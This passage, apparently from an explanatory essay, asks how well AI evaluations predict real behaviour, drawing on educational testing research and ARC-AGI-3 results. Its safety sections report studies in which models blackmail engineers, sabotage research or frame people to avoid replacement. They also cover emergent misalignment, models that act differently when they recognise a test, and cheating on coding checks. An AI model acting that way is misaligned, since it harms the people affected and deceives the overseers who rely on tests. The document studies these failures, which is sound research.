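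Results on a handful of long tasks are weak evidence on their own, as SWE-Marathon shows. If the model that Mehta and colleagues trained kept its one earlier success when its total rose to five, only four results changed, all for the better. Even if the training had made no difference, all four changes would favour the trained model one time in 16. The gains on the other five benchmarks make luck a less likely explanation.

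Evaluators of AI models have some advantages over school examiners. A model can attempt hundreds of long tasks in parallel without tiring, and evaluators can repeat each task to check whether a success was luck. They still have to write the tasks and mark the results, and repeating three tasks a thousand times would not show how well the model does on a fourth.

Tests that resemble real work can predict performance in it better, for both people and models, because they include demands that short questions leave out. They can easily lose this advantage if they have only a few tasks or if people can prepare for those specific tasks. Even a large, unfamiliar set of realistic tasks will give misleading results if the marking rewards something other than the result people want, so evaluators also need to check what happens when someone uses the finished work.

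## Can a test measure the ability to learn something new?

Most tests, however realistic, measure what someone can do today. An employer choosing a trainee also wants to know how quickly that person will learn the rest of the job. In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), Bransford and Schwartz argued that research on transfer had largely missed the ability to learn new things because its experiments typically kept participants away from books, colleagues and feedback. They called this sequestered problem solving, after the juries that courts isolate from outside information.

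They wanted researchers to also measure preparation for future learning, which is how well earlier learning helps people learn something new when they have the means to do so. For example, no degree course makes someone an expert teacher, but a good one should help a graduate learn more from their first year in a classroom.

Their colleague Kay Burgess asked fifth-graders and college students for a plan to save their state's bald eagles. The college students spelled better, but neither group produced a workable plan. Burgess then asked what they would want to find out. The fifth-graders asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles and whether today's threats are the same as the original ones. The college students' extra schooling had made almost no difference to their plans but quite a lot to their questions.

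Schwartz and colleagues later gave the problem to groups of school principals. Their plans also failed, except for one by a former biology teacher. When asked how they would learn to solve the problem, the principals doubted their first ideas, began searching online and thought of people who might know. A test that allows only one unaided attempt gives no credit for these responses.

Good questions are only an early sign of learning, since someone can ask them and still learn little from the answers. A better test would give people something to learn from, then check whether they had learned it.

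### A test with a lesson inside it

Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin published an experiment of this kind in 2004, with ninth-graders studying statistics. The pupils first worked on questions such as whether a high jumper or a long jumper had broken a record by more. One group learned and practised a method for making such comparisons. The other group tried to invent a method, though pupils seldom invent a correct one.

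Everyone then took a test. Half of each group got a version with a worked example showing how to compare results measured on different scales. A later question on the test required that method.

The pupils who had tried to invent a method did better than the other group on the later question only when the test included the worked example. Otherwise, the two groups did about equally well. A school that used only the ordinary version of the test, without the example, would have concluded that the two lessons were equally good.

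The design is called double transfer because pupils transfer their learning twice. They use the earlier lesson to make sense of the worked example, then use the example to answer the later question. All four combinations of lesson and test are necessary because, if every pupil had seen the example, the inventors' higher scores might have meant only that they already knew more.

The experiment is better evidence for this kind of test than for teaching by invention. TIE, an organisation that serves international schools, describes later studies in which worked examples generally seemed to prepare students better than inventing did. The researchers suspected that the examples gave students basic knowledge organised in a more useful way.

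### Efficiency, innovation and gains from help

Schwartz and colleagues distinguish two ways learners can improve. Efficiency is applying a known method quickly and accurately, and innovation is using what one knows to work out a method for an unfamiliar problem. A bookkeeper may process invoices efficiently but not know what to do when the tax rules change. In slides for a talk, Schwartz calls someone who is only efficient a routine expert, someone with many new ideas but little skill an "annoying novice", and someone who is both efficient and innovative an adaptive expert. Sequestered tests mostly measure efficiency.

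Dynamic assessment tries to measure how well each pupil learns. The examiner tests a pupil, gives some help and tests again. The score is either the pupil's improvement or the number of hints the pupil needed. Two pupils who both score 40 out of 100 would look equal on an ordinary test, but after an hour of teaching, one might score 70 and the other 45.

The main weakness of this approach is that gain scores tend to be unreliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, with the rest due to chance. If scores are equally spread out on both tests, and luck on one is unrelated to luck on the other, then

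reliability of gain = (average reliability of the two tests − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

Two good tests might each have a reliability of .9 and correlate at .8. The reliability of the gain between them is then (.9 − .8) ÷ (1 − .8), or .5. Subtracting the scores removes most of the lasting differences between pupils but keeps the random error from both tests. Gain scores are more reliable when pupils differ a lot in how much they learn, because this lowers the correlation between the tests. If the correlation were .5, the reliability of the gain would be .8.

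Schwartz and Martin's experiment largely avoids this problem because it compares group averages. An examiner trying to decide which of two pupils learns faster cannot average over a group.

### Games without instructions

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Under this definition, a high score at chess is weak evidence of intelligence unless one also knows how much practice went into it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet thinks a general intelligence should be able to handle any new task on its own, without specific training for it.

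In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games designed to measure the ability to learn something new. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. The games come with no explanation, so the player has to work out by trial and error what the squares represent, what the actions do and how to win. It can apply what it learns on one level to the next.

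ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, allowing them one attempt per game. At least two people beat each game, which is all ARC Prize means when it says that people can solve 100 percent of them. But on the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, ARC Prize finds the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model scores 100 percent if it completes every level in that many actions or fewer. People who got stuck don't count towards the median, so 100 percent is well above what a typical participant would score.

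At launch, the best commercial model scored 0.51 percent on the hidden games. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra under two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and a summary replaces the older parts when the record gets too long. The table combines these scores with the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

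| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the standard set-up, at 81.2 percent.

In a run where it kept its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra beat the human median on 96 percent of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. The model's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, which is at least $170 per game because there are at most 110 hidden games. By comparison, ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

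### How much of the score is memory?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could keep its reasoning, which suggests that some low scores came from forgetting. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with this change. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had won it.

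People remember what they were thinking a moment ago without writing it down, so keeping the model's reasoning makes the comparison with people fairer. The standard set-up is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions.

Other kinds of help are harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe software that has a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With no change to its weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games with the software and 13.33 percent without the software. Some of the difference came from second attempts, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

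This is much like dynamic assessment. The 13 percent is the model's result without this help, and the 95 percent is its result after people had supplied a good method of learning. Both are useful, but only the first is evidence of whether the model would find such a method by itself. Chollet makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Official tests exclude software made for the benchmark but allow general settings that any customer can use.

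### Learning that disappears

A person who spends an afternoon on one of these games will probably remember some of it the next day. A model can work out the rules on the first level and use them to win the last, but it then starts a new session with no memory of the game, because its weights haven't changed. It keeps what it learned only if someone saves notes for the next session or trains it further. The manuals that GPT-5.6 wrote for Gemini 3.7 Flash show that such notes can also pass from one model to another.

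This forgetting lets testers repeat a game from scratch, which can make gain scores more reliable. In the earlier example, the gain had a reliability of .5 because luck accounted for half of the variation. Averaging ten fresh runs of both tests would cut the variation from luck to a tenth of its size and raise the reliability to about .9. Averaging would not help if the model happened to suit the particular games in the test.

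The forgetting matters more to an employer, because a new employee who learns the billing system in the first month should be faster in the sixth. A high ARC-AGI-3 score shows that a model can learn within one session, but not that it will improve over months of use. To measure that, an employer could give two copies of a model the same series of related jobs in separate sessions and let only one copy keep its notes. Without the second copy for comparison, the employer couldn't tell whether the model had improved or the later jobs were easier.

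### Can developers prepare for a test of learning?

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes during a game but not the experience it had beforehand, which is also part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. Like Sutskever's two students, two players can earn the same score after very different amounts of practice. By Chollet's definition, the one who practised less is far more intelligent. Outsiders usually can't find out how much practice a model has had.

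Hidden games make it much harder to succeed by memorising solutions. They also show when people have adjusted a system too closely to the public games. One competitor told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. But the hidden games have the same format as the public ones, like a parallel form of the same test, so a high score could still come from broader practice with similar games.

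Whether such practice is a problem depends on what it teaches. A model that learns to try every control, keep track of the results and test its guesses will score higher, and those habits are useful well beyond these games. Its score would also rise if it learned that a shrinking bar at the edge of the screen usually shows how many moves remain, but that would help it with little else.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robustly it can model new environments, and expects many failures on open-ended work. ARC Prize also stresses that the games are limited. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal. A new employee, by contrast, often has to learn from colleagues who disagree, or finds out months later that an early decision was wrong. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4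 in early 2027 to test whether models can come up with new ideas.

Preparing for a test of learning is harder than preparing for a test with fixed answers, but some of the preparation shifts from the questions to the style of learning the test requires. Official scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to 100 percent in under eight months. Better memory within a session explains a good part of that rise, and the mathematical proofs of the same year make it unlikely that the rest came entirely from narrow practice. The best models can now learn small, predictable games at least as efficiently as the people who finish them. These scores don't measure how quickly the models would learn a company's billing system, which would require a test that includes one.

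## Does good behaviour in a safety test carry over to real use?

Unlike an exam, which shows what pupils can do when they know someone is watching, a safety evaluation of how a model tends to behave has to predict what the model will do when nobody is testing it. Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the 1920s, when they tried to find out whether schoolchildren were honest.

### Are honest children honest everywhere?

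Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave honesty tests to 10,865 pupils, who spent an average of four hours each on them, according to Fairchild (2006). In one test, pupils answered vocabulary questions and handed in their papers. The researchers secretly copied the answers, returned the papers with an answer key for the pupils to mark their own work, and then checked the marked papers against the copies for changed answers. In another test, each pupil got a numbered box containing puzzles and a dime, which seemed to belong to a puzzle the class wasn't using. The researchers checked which boxes came back without the dime.

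Hartshorne and May wanted tests with "low visibility", meaning pupils would not suspect anything. They also wanted examiners to avoid deceiving pupils, which is hard to reconcile with planting a dime to test their honesty. They admitted that no method met all ten of their requirements.

Correlations between different kinds of test were low, so a child who cheated in one situation might well be honest in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was not a single trait. They thought a child's conduct depended mainly on the situation, what the child had learned in similar situations, and whether the child saw what the behaviour implied. May connected this to transfer, arguing that habits carry over only between situations that share elements. This was the theory of Thorndike, who directed the division that ran the study.

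In a later reanalysis, *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963), Burton argued that children do differ somewhat in general honesty, but that the situation still matters a great deal.

The two views are fairly easy to reconcile, because total scores across many tests can correlate strongly even when single tests correlate weakly, as happens with practical science tasks. If single honesty tests correlate at .2, the formula that Shavelson and colleagues applied to those tasks gives a correlation of about .83 between the totals from two sets of 20 tests. A researcher would then know fairly well which children cheat more in general, but still couldn't predict whether a particular child would keep a dime in a single test.

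Low correlations concern prediction, not whether lessons in honesty work. A more direct finding is that children in organisations that claimed to teach honesty cheated about as much as other children. But nobody assigned children to these organisations at random, and children enrolled in Sunday schools did behave somewhat better than those who weren't.

### Do alignment tests agree with one another?

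Alignment is how well a model's behaviour fits the intentions and values people want it to follow. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests for problems such as deception, flattery and cheating on coding tasks. The average correlation between two tests was only .107, compared with .64 for Kearns's reasoning tasks.

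One factor still accounted for 28 percent of the variation in scores, more than the 15 to 21 percent expected by chance if the tests were unrelated. All the models came from one company and may have been fairly similar in alignment, which would lower the correlations, as range restriction does in hiring. For now, though, a good result on one alignment test does little to predict the result on the next, much as Hartshorne and May found with their pupils.

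By the same formula, the totals from two sets of 50 such tests would correlate at about .86. An overall alignment score could therefore be quite stable even though its parts barely correlate, but that stability would not by itself make the score meaningful. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness*, accept that people differ morally in ways that predict how they fare at work and elsewhere, but they doubt that anyone can measure overall goodness accurately. Someone would have to decide, for example, how much weight to give honesty relative to compassion.

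They also point out that a total score may only summarise its parts. Socioeconomic status, for example, summarises a person's income and education but need not cause either. If alignment is like that, a model's total score could rise because the model flatters people less, while its tendency to sabotage work stays the same.

### Training on situations like the test

Anthropic has studied how training for one safety test affects behaviour elsewhere. In the test, a model works on its own in a fictional job and has a harmful way to reach its goal or avoid replacement, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Evaluators call this kind of trap a honeypot.

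In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material. Before this fine-tuning, the model misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across three of these tests. The table gives the amount of material in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar traps, with responses that avoid the bait | 30 million | 15% |
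| Similar traps, with responses that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The small improvement is surprising because every example in the second row showed an assistant refusing a trap much like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues produced the better examples by giving the model extra instructions as it wrote, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training on the examples.

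Training on traps similar to the honeypots had a more serious weakness. It reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots but not on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of problems. This is the safety counterpart of score inflation, and it made the honeypots less useful as a warning. The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such traps and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

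The model trained on the advice conversations did better on both the honeypots and a broader assessment. In the conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it. But the user could typically reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model has the same choice in the honeypots. In Holyoak and Koh's terms, the two share a structure despite their different surface features.

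The result resembles Judd's report that boys who knew why underwater targets look displaced adjusted faster to a new depth. The comparison is loose, because Kutasov and colleagues changed more than whether a response gave reasons. They also had Claude rewrite each response in the advice conversations to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time. The advice conversations therefore did little by themselves, and the benefit came from better responses, which may have been better in several ways.

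### Do reasons help more than rules?

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) varied the reasons more carefully. After pretraining, they trained models on documents about how a model should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained certain tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these tastes by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed those tastes. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. An evaluator who asked both copies only about cheese could have missed the difference.

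Li and colleagues then used the method to reduce misbehaviour like that in the honeypot tests, where a model learns that its company may replace it. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 68 to 5 percent in one open model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the earlier documents, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 percent. With much more fine-tuning, however, the second model almost never misbehaved even without the documents, so the documents may help less when developers train on a larger scale.

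They also compared three versions of the same five rules: one without reasons, one with explanations, and one with many detailed sub-rules. Explanations and sub-rules both reduced misbehaviour. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes twisted a rule to justify doing harm. One model did this in 20 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent when the rules were explained and 12 percent when sub-rules were added. Explaining the rules seems to help, but so does covering more cases, as research on varied practice would predict.

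Outsiders can repeat much of this second study because it used open models and its code is public. Kutasov and colleagues' results are harder to check. Anthropic chose the tests, used its own models to write the training examples, and measured the improvement partly with its own automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover, and that most of their experiments used smaller models. In their favour, the models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the original scenarios, so they can't have learned about the test during pretraining.

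### Can good behaviour spread from one subject to another?

Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to train broad habits instead of correcting one fault. They wrote realistic conversations that called for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including law, education and health. They then trained two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, replacing 5 percent of one copy's usual training with conversations graded for these traits.

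That copy did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

A stricter version used only conversations about health. The resulting model did better than the copy with ordinary training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. In one of these tests, the coding tasks were impossible, so the only way to pass was to cheat. The model avoided cheating 40.0 percent of the time, compared with 13.6 percent for the copy. Few experiments on people have found transfer between such distant subjects.

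Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several other explanations. When they kept the same mixed conversations but graded them for general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven when they graded for the traits. So extra conversations on these topics weren't enough without that grading. A model can also pass many safety tests by refusing, and the trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests on the alignment tests, against 13.2 percent for the other copy. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they compared only questions that both copies had answered.

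Training on health conversations improved behaviour in programming, but training on traps barely helped beyond the traps. The training method probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Kutasov and colleagues mostly used fine-tuning but saw similar effects when they used the same traps in reinforcement learning. The difference more likely comes from what the examples had in common. A model can handle many examples of a trap by learning to spot that kind of trap, whereas it has to admit what it doesn't know to be truthful about either a doubtful cancer study or a failed piece of code. This explanation is a guess, since the two companies used different models and tests.

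### When narrow training makes a model worse everywhere

Bad behaviour can also carry over to new settings. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Jagadeesh and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning two models to give bad medical advice. One had not yet had reinforcement learning, and the other had completed the training for beneficial traits. The table shows how many points each lost on a 100-point scale.

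| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 35 | 31 |
| General misalignment | 36 | 8 |
| Questions about alignment | 46 | 7 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 27 | 16 |

Both models were trained to give worse medical advice, and both did. The first also got much worse at things the training didn't cover, while the second mostly stayed the same. The beneficial traits may not be the reason, because long ordinary reinforcement learning might have protected the second model just as well.

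Human learning has few parallels to this. A nurse who picks up a dangerous habit on one ward doesn't usually start lying about unrelated matters. One explanation for the model's behaviour is that pretraining teaches it to imitate many kinds of character, because the internet contains text by and about all kinds of people. Later training makes some of these characters more likely than others. A careless or malicious character is likely to give harmful medical advice, so training a model on such advice also makes that character's other habits more likely.

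Some evidence supports this account. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work in which researchers found patterns inside models that correspond to toxic characters. Strengthening those patterns made the models misbehave more on many tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one honeypot when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, as though its safety training had attached partly to the character called Claude.

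Emergent misalignment means that a safety test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A company that fine-tunes a safe model on its own customer records can't assume that the rest of the model's behaviour has stayed the same, even if the records seem harmless, as medical queries might.

### Do questionnaires reveal how a model will behave?

Asking a model about its attitudes takes much less work than building realistic situations. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then gave them related tasks. They compared the sexism scores with how the models worded reference letters for men and women, the racism scores with the neighbourhoods the models recommended to black and white users, and the morality scores with the models' advice on everyday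 dilemmas.

None of the questionnaires predicted the models' behaviour. Their correlations with the tasks were weak or negative, and for sexism and racism the models that scored best on the questionnaire often did worse on the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled women's reference letters with words about warmth and generosity, which research links to worse chances of being hired. The questionnaires still looked sound by one common check, because models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47), as theory and studies of people would predict.

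Some answers were too unstable to predict anything. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, one small model gave the same answer to only 19 percent of the sexism questions. Instability can't be the whole explanation, since other models were more consistent. Direct questions about women or race may also trigger responses learned in safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't.

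These results come from one task per attitude and only 16 models, after a seventeenth was left out because it couldn't follow the task instructions. Word counts are also a rough measure of sexism in a letter. Still, the negative correlations are a good reason not to treat a model's stated opinions as evidence about its conduct.

Hartshorne and May also wrote tests of children's moral knowledge, which they described in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*. Fairchild reports that they similarly found no clear relation between what an individual child knew about right and wrong and how that child behaved, though they did find one when they compared whole groups of children. Jung and colleagues note that adults' scores on such questionnaires do have some connection with their behaviour, so the connection is weaker for models than for the people the questionnaires were written for.

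### What if the model recognises the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. It matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it takes for tests and 10 percent of those it takes for real. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, evaluators will see it misbehave 1.9 percent of the time, while users it never mistakes for testers will see 10 percent.

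Pupils who suspected a trap could have misled Hartshorne and May in the same way, which is why the researchers wanted tests with low visibility, meaning tests that wouldn't arouse suspicion. A model is harder to fool than a pupil in some respects. Its pretraining may include published safety tests and discussions of them. Even without that knowledge, a scenario looks contrived if the only engineer who can shut the model down is also having an affair.

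One way to check whether good behaviour carries over is to base tests on real conversations. Sixteen of the 53 tests in Jagadeesh and colleagues' study drew on conversations with OpenAI's users. Training for beneficial traits improved results on 14 of the 16, so the model wasn't only learning to perform in artificial tests. But the average gain on these 16 tests was 3.6 points, roughly a third of the gain on the other 37, which works out at about 11.5 points given the overall average of 9.1.

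Evaluation awareness could explain part of that difference, and Jagadeesh and colleagues don't claim to have ruled it out. The choice of tests could also explain part of it, since tests built to provoke bad behaviour leave more room for improvement than ordinary conversations do.

Awareness of being tested may also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the honeypots as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in fiction would. If so, the test might exaggerate how often Claude would blackmail a real engineer, and an evaluator might therefore be tempted to dismiss the behaviour.

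Suppose evaluators running a security test tell a model that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. If the model ignores signs that its surroundings are real and continues the task, it may break into a real company's systems.

People who believe they are in a drill could make the same mistake, and the false instructions would be partly to blame. But a model that behaves recklessly whenever it classifies a situation as a test will do harm when it misclassifies a real one. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore worth taking seriously even if the model's output identifies the situation as a test. Such output also makes good behaviour weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

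### Why an average score can't establish safety

A test that is right about most pupils most of the time can be good enough for a school. But safety evaluations often have to support a claim that something very harmful will almost never happen, and an average score is poorly suited to supporting such a claim.

An average score counts minor and serious failures equally. Suppose one model gives evasive answers to 4 requests in 100, and another handles 99 well but deletes a customer's files on the remaining one. The second model scores higher, though most companies would prefer the first.

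An average failure rate also doesn't show which situations the failures occur in. A rate of 1 percent could mean that a model misbehaves once in a hundred tries in every situation, or that it misbehaves every time in one situation out of a hundred. In the second case, everyone in that situation gets the harmful result. Thousands of copies of a model can make the same bad choice on the same day, whereas dishonest employees usually act separately.

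Rare failures are also hard to observe. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *n* × *p* is about 3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Both figures depend on the tests being a fair sample of real use.

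Honeypots get around part of this problem by making temptation common, which is why Kutasov and colleagues could measure rates like 22 percent. But those rates don't measure how often harm will occur in real use. If one session in 100,000 contains a temptation of this kind and the model gives in 1 percent of the time, harm will occur once in ten million sessions. With 100 million sessions a day, that is ten cases a day. Nobody knows well how often real sessions contain such temptations, and the frequency will change as companies give models more access and independence.

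Kutasov and colleagues likewise say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero on the honeypots doesn't guarantee safety outside those tests. Hartshorne and May similarly claimed to have measured deception only in the kinds of situation they had studied.

Good behaviour carries over from training to unfamiliar tests, sometimes further than human learning usually does. It carries over best when training covers varied situations and the reasons behind the right choice. A good result on a particular safety test is much weaker evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. It reveals little about other kinds of misbehaviour, and even less if the developer has trained the model on similar tests. For common faults, such as flattery or overconfident medical advice, large and varied tests that include real conversations can give a fair idea of what users will see. But a model could pass every current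 test for rare, very harmful actions and still pose a risk that most people would consider far too high.

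## How should AI evaluations be designed in light of this evidence?

An evaluator should start from the conclusion people want to draw from a score. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, developed a method for this called argument-based validation. The evaluator writes down the conclusion, lists each step of reasoning from the score to the conclusion, and concentrates on testing the weakest step.

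Suppose a model scores 85 percent on a coding benchmark, and a company wants to conclude that the model can repair its billing software unsupervised. The argument from the score to that conclusion has four steps.

| Step | What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model really solved the tasks marked as passed | Have engineers review a sample of passes and failures |
| Generalisation | It would score about 85 percent on other tasks of the same kind | Give it new tasks of that kind |
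| Extrapolation | Success on these tasks carries over to billing software | Try it on old faults from the company's own files |
| Decision | Working unsupervised would do more good than harm | Estimate what its mistakes would cost, including rare ones |

Extending the benchmark from 500 tasks to 5,000 would strengthen only the second step. The third step is probably weaker, and the company could learn more about it from 50 of its own old faults. In a safety evaluation, the weakest step is often the one from behaviour in the test to behaviour in real use.

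*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to see how well benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. It warns that unnoticed gaps between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims, misdirected research and badly founded policy, and it provides a checklist for benchmark developers. Following such advice helps when a benchmark is being built, but even a sound benchmark can become misleading once AI developers prepare for it.

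### Finding where a score can be inflated

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, describe a way to find a test's weak points before anyone exploits them. They break performance into elements, such as knowing how to plot a line or being used to a certain question format. Each element has a test weight, which is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes:

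test weight = change in score ÷ change in performance on the element

Each element also has an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. Inference weights are a matter of judgement, and nobody can calculate them exactly. Scores are easiest to inflate where the two weights differ most. For example, a test writer might always draw graphs that slope upwards, even though the conclusion is supposed to cover all straight lines. Lessons on upward slopes then raise the score more than they should, and lessons on downward slopes don't raise it at all.

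The same comparison works for SWE-bench Verified. Guessing the function name that the hidden checks expected had a test weight but no inference weight, while the reverse was true of writing code that colleagues can maintain. A developer who wanted a higher score therefore had a reason to work on guessing names and neglect maintainability.

### Putting audit questions inside the test

Koretz and Béguin propose a "self-monitoring assessment", which mixes unfamiliar audit questions in with a test's routine ones. Some audit questions cover relevant material that the test usually leaves out, and others cover the usual material in an unfamiliar style. For example, if every routine question on Pythagoras' theorem has a whole-number answer, an audit question could give pupils a calculator and a triangle whose sides are not whole numbers, so that pupils who had only memorised 3, 4 and 5 could not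 answer it.

A pupil who does much better on the routine questions than on the audit questions may have an inflated score. Both kinds of question appear in the same exam, so pupils have no reason to try less hard on the audit questions, as they might on a separate test that didn't count.

The audit questions may simply be harder, however, so the evaluator needs to know how large the gap would be without any special preparation. The designers can measure this by including audit questions in the test's first year, before anyone has prepared for it. But they don't yet know which features will become predictable, and teachers get to see the audit questions. If the designers wait a few years, they can target the shortcuts that teachers actually use, but they can no longer measure the original gap.

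Another option is to give both kinds of question to pupils in a place that doesn't use the test. Koretz and Béguin consider this expensive and point out that the other schools have little to gain from taking part. The comparison also assumes that the audit questions are harder by the same amount for both groups, which may be false if their schools teach different material. An AI evaluator can do something similar far more cheaply by testing a model that nobody has tuned for the benchmark.

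### What happened in New York?

In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) used three pilot studies to test whether audit questions would detect score inflation on New York's mathematics tests for fourth, seventh and eighth grade. They already knew that the state's scores were inflated. In the first three years of the testing programme, the average eighth-grade score on the state test had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's score on the national assessment had over a similar period.

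The first pilot included six audit questions in each version of a trial test that didn't count. The second used the real test but could give each pupil only four audit questions. The third took advantage of the state's newly lengthened tests, which included questions on parts of the curriculum that the state had never tested before.

The researchers had no results from before teachers began preparing pupils, so they couldn't tell how much harder the audit questions were to begin with. Instead, they checked whether the gap between routine and audit scores was largest where they expected the most score inflation. They were especially interested in pupils who had scored just below the pass mark the year before, because a school gains most by getting those pupils to pass.

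In fourth grade, the gap was larger for these pupils in all seven test versions that were reliable enough to use. The only two usable seventh-grade versions showed the same pattern. In eighth grade, one version showed the expected difference, another showed essentially none, and two from the first pilot showed no clear pattern.

Koretz and colleagues had to discard nearly half of the versions because the gap between a pupil's two scores was too unreliable. This was mainly because each pupil answered so few audit questions. Some audit questions were also too similar to the routine ones. The researchers had changed only small details so that they could be sure what caused any difference in scores, and in seventh grade most sets of audit questions were barely harder than the routine questions.

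The eighth-grade part of the third pilot failed for a more encouraging reason. The state had apparently made the whole test less predictable, so the audit questions no longer stood out. A small gap can therefore mean either that the scores are sound or that the audit is too weak to detect a problem.

An AI evaluator can check whether an audit is able to detect score inflation by deliberately tuning a copy of the model on the routine questions. If the audit doesn't detect inflation in that copy, it is too weak. Education researchers could not reasonably do this with a class of children. AI evaluators can also ask hundreds of audit questions, which avoids the main cause of the audit's failure in New York, where there were too few. They still have to write audit questions that differ enough from the routine ones.

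### How much of a score is inflation?

Suppose an evaluator gives two models a benchmark of 200 routine questions and 100 audit questions. A developer has tuned one model for the benchmark, and the other is an untuned reference model.

| | Routine questions | Audit questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Reference model | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The reference model's gap suggests that the audit questions are naturally 10 points harder. The other 20 points of the tuned model's gap are the estimated inflation:

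estimated inflation = (90 − 60) − (60 − 50) = 20 points

The tuned model's corrected score on the routine questions would then be about 70 percent. That is still about 10 points above the reference model, instead of the apparent 30.

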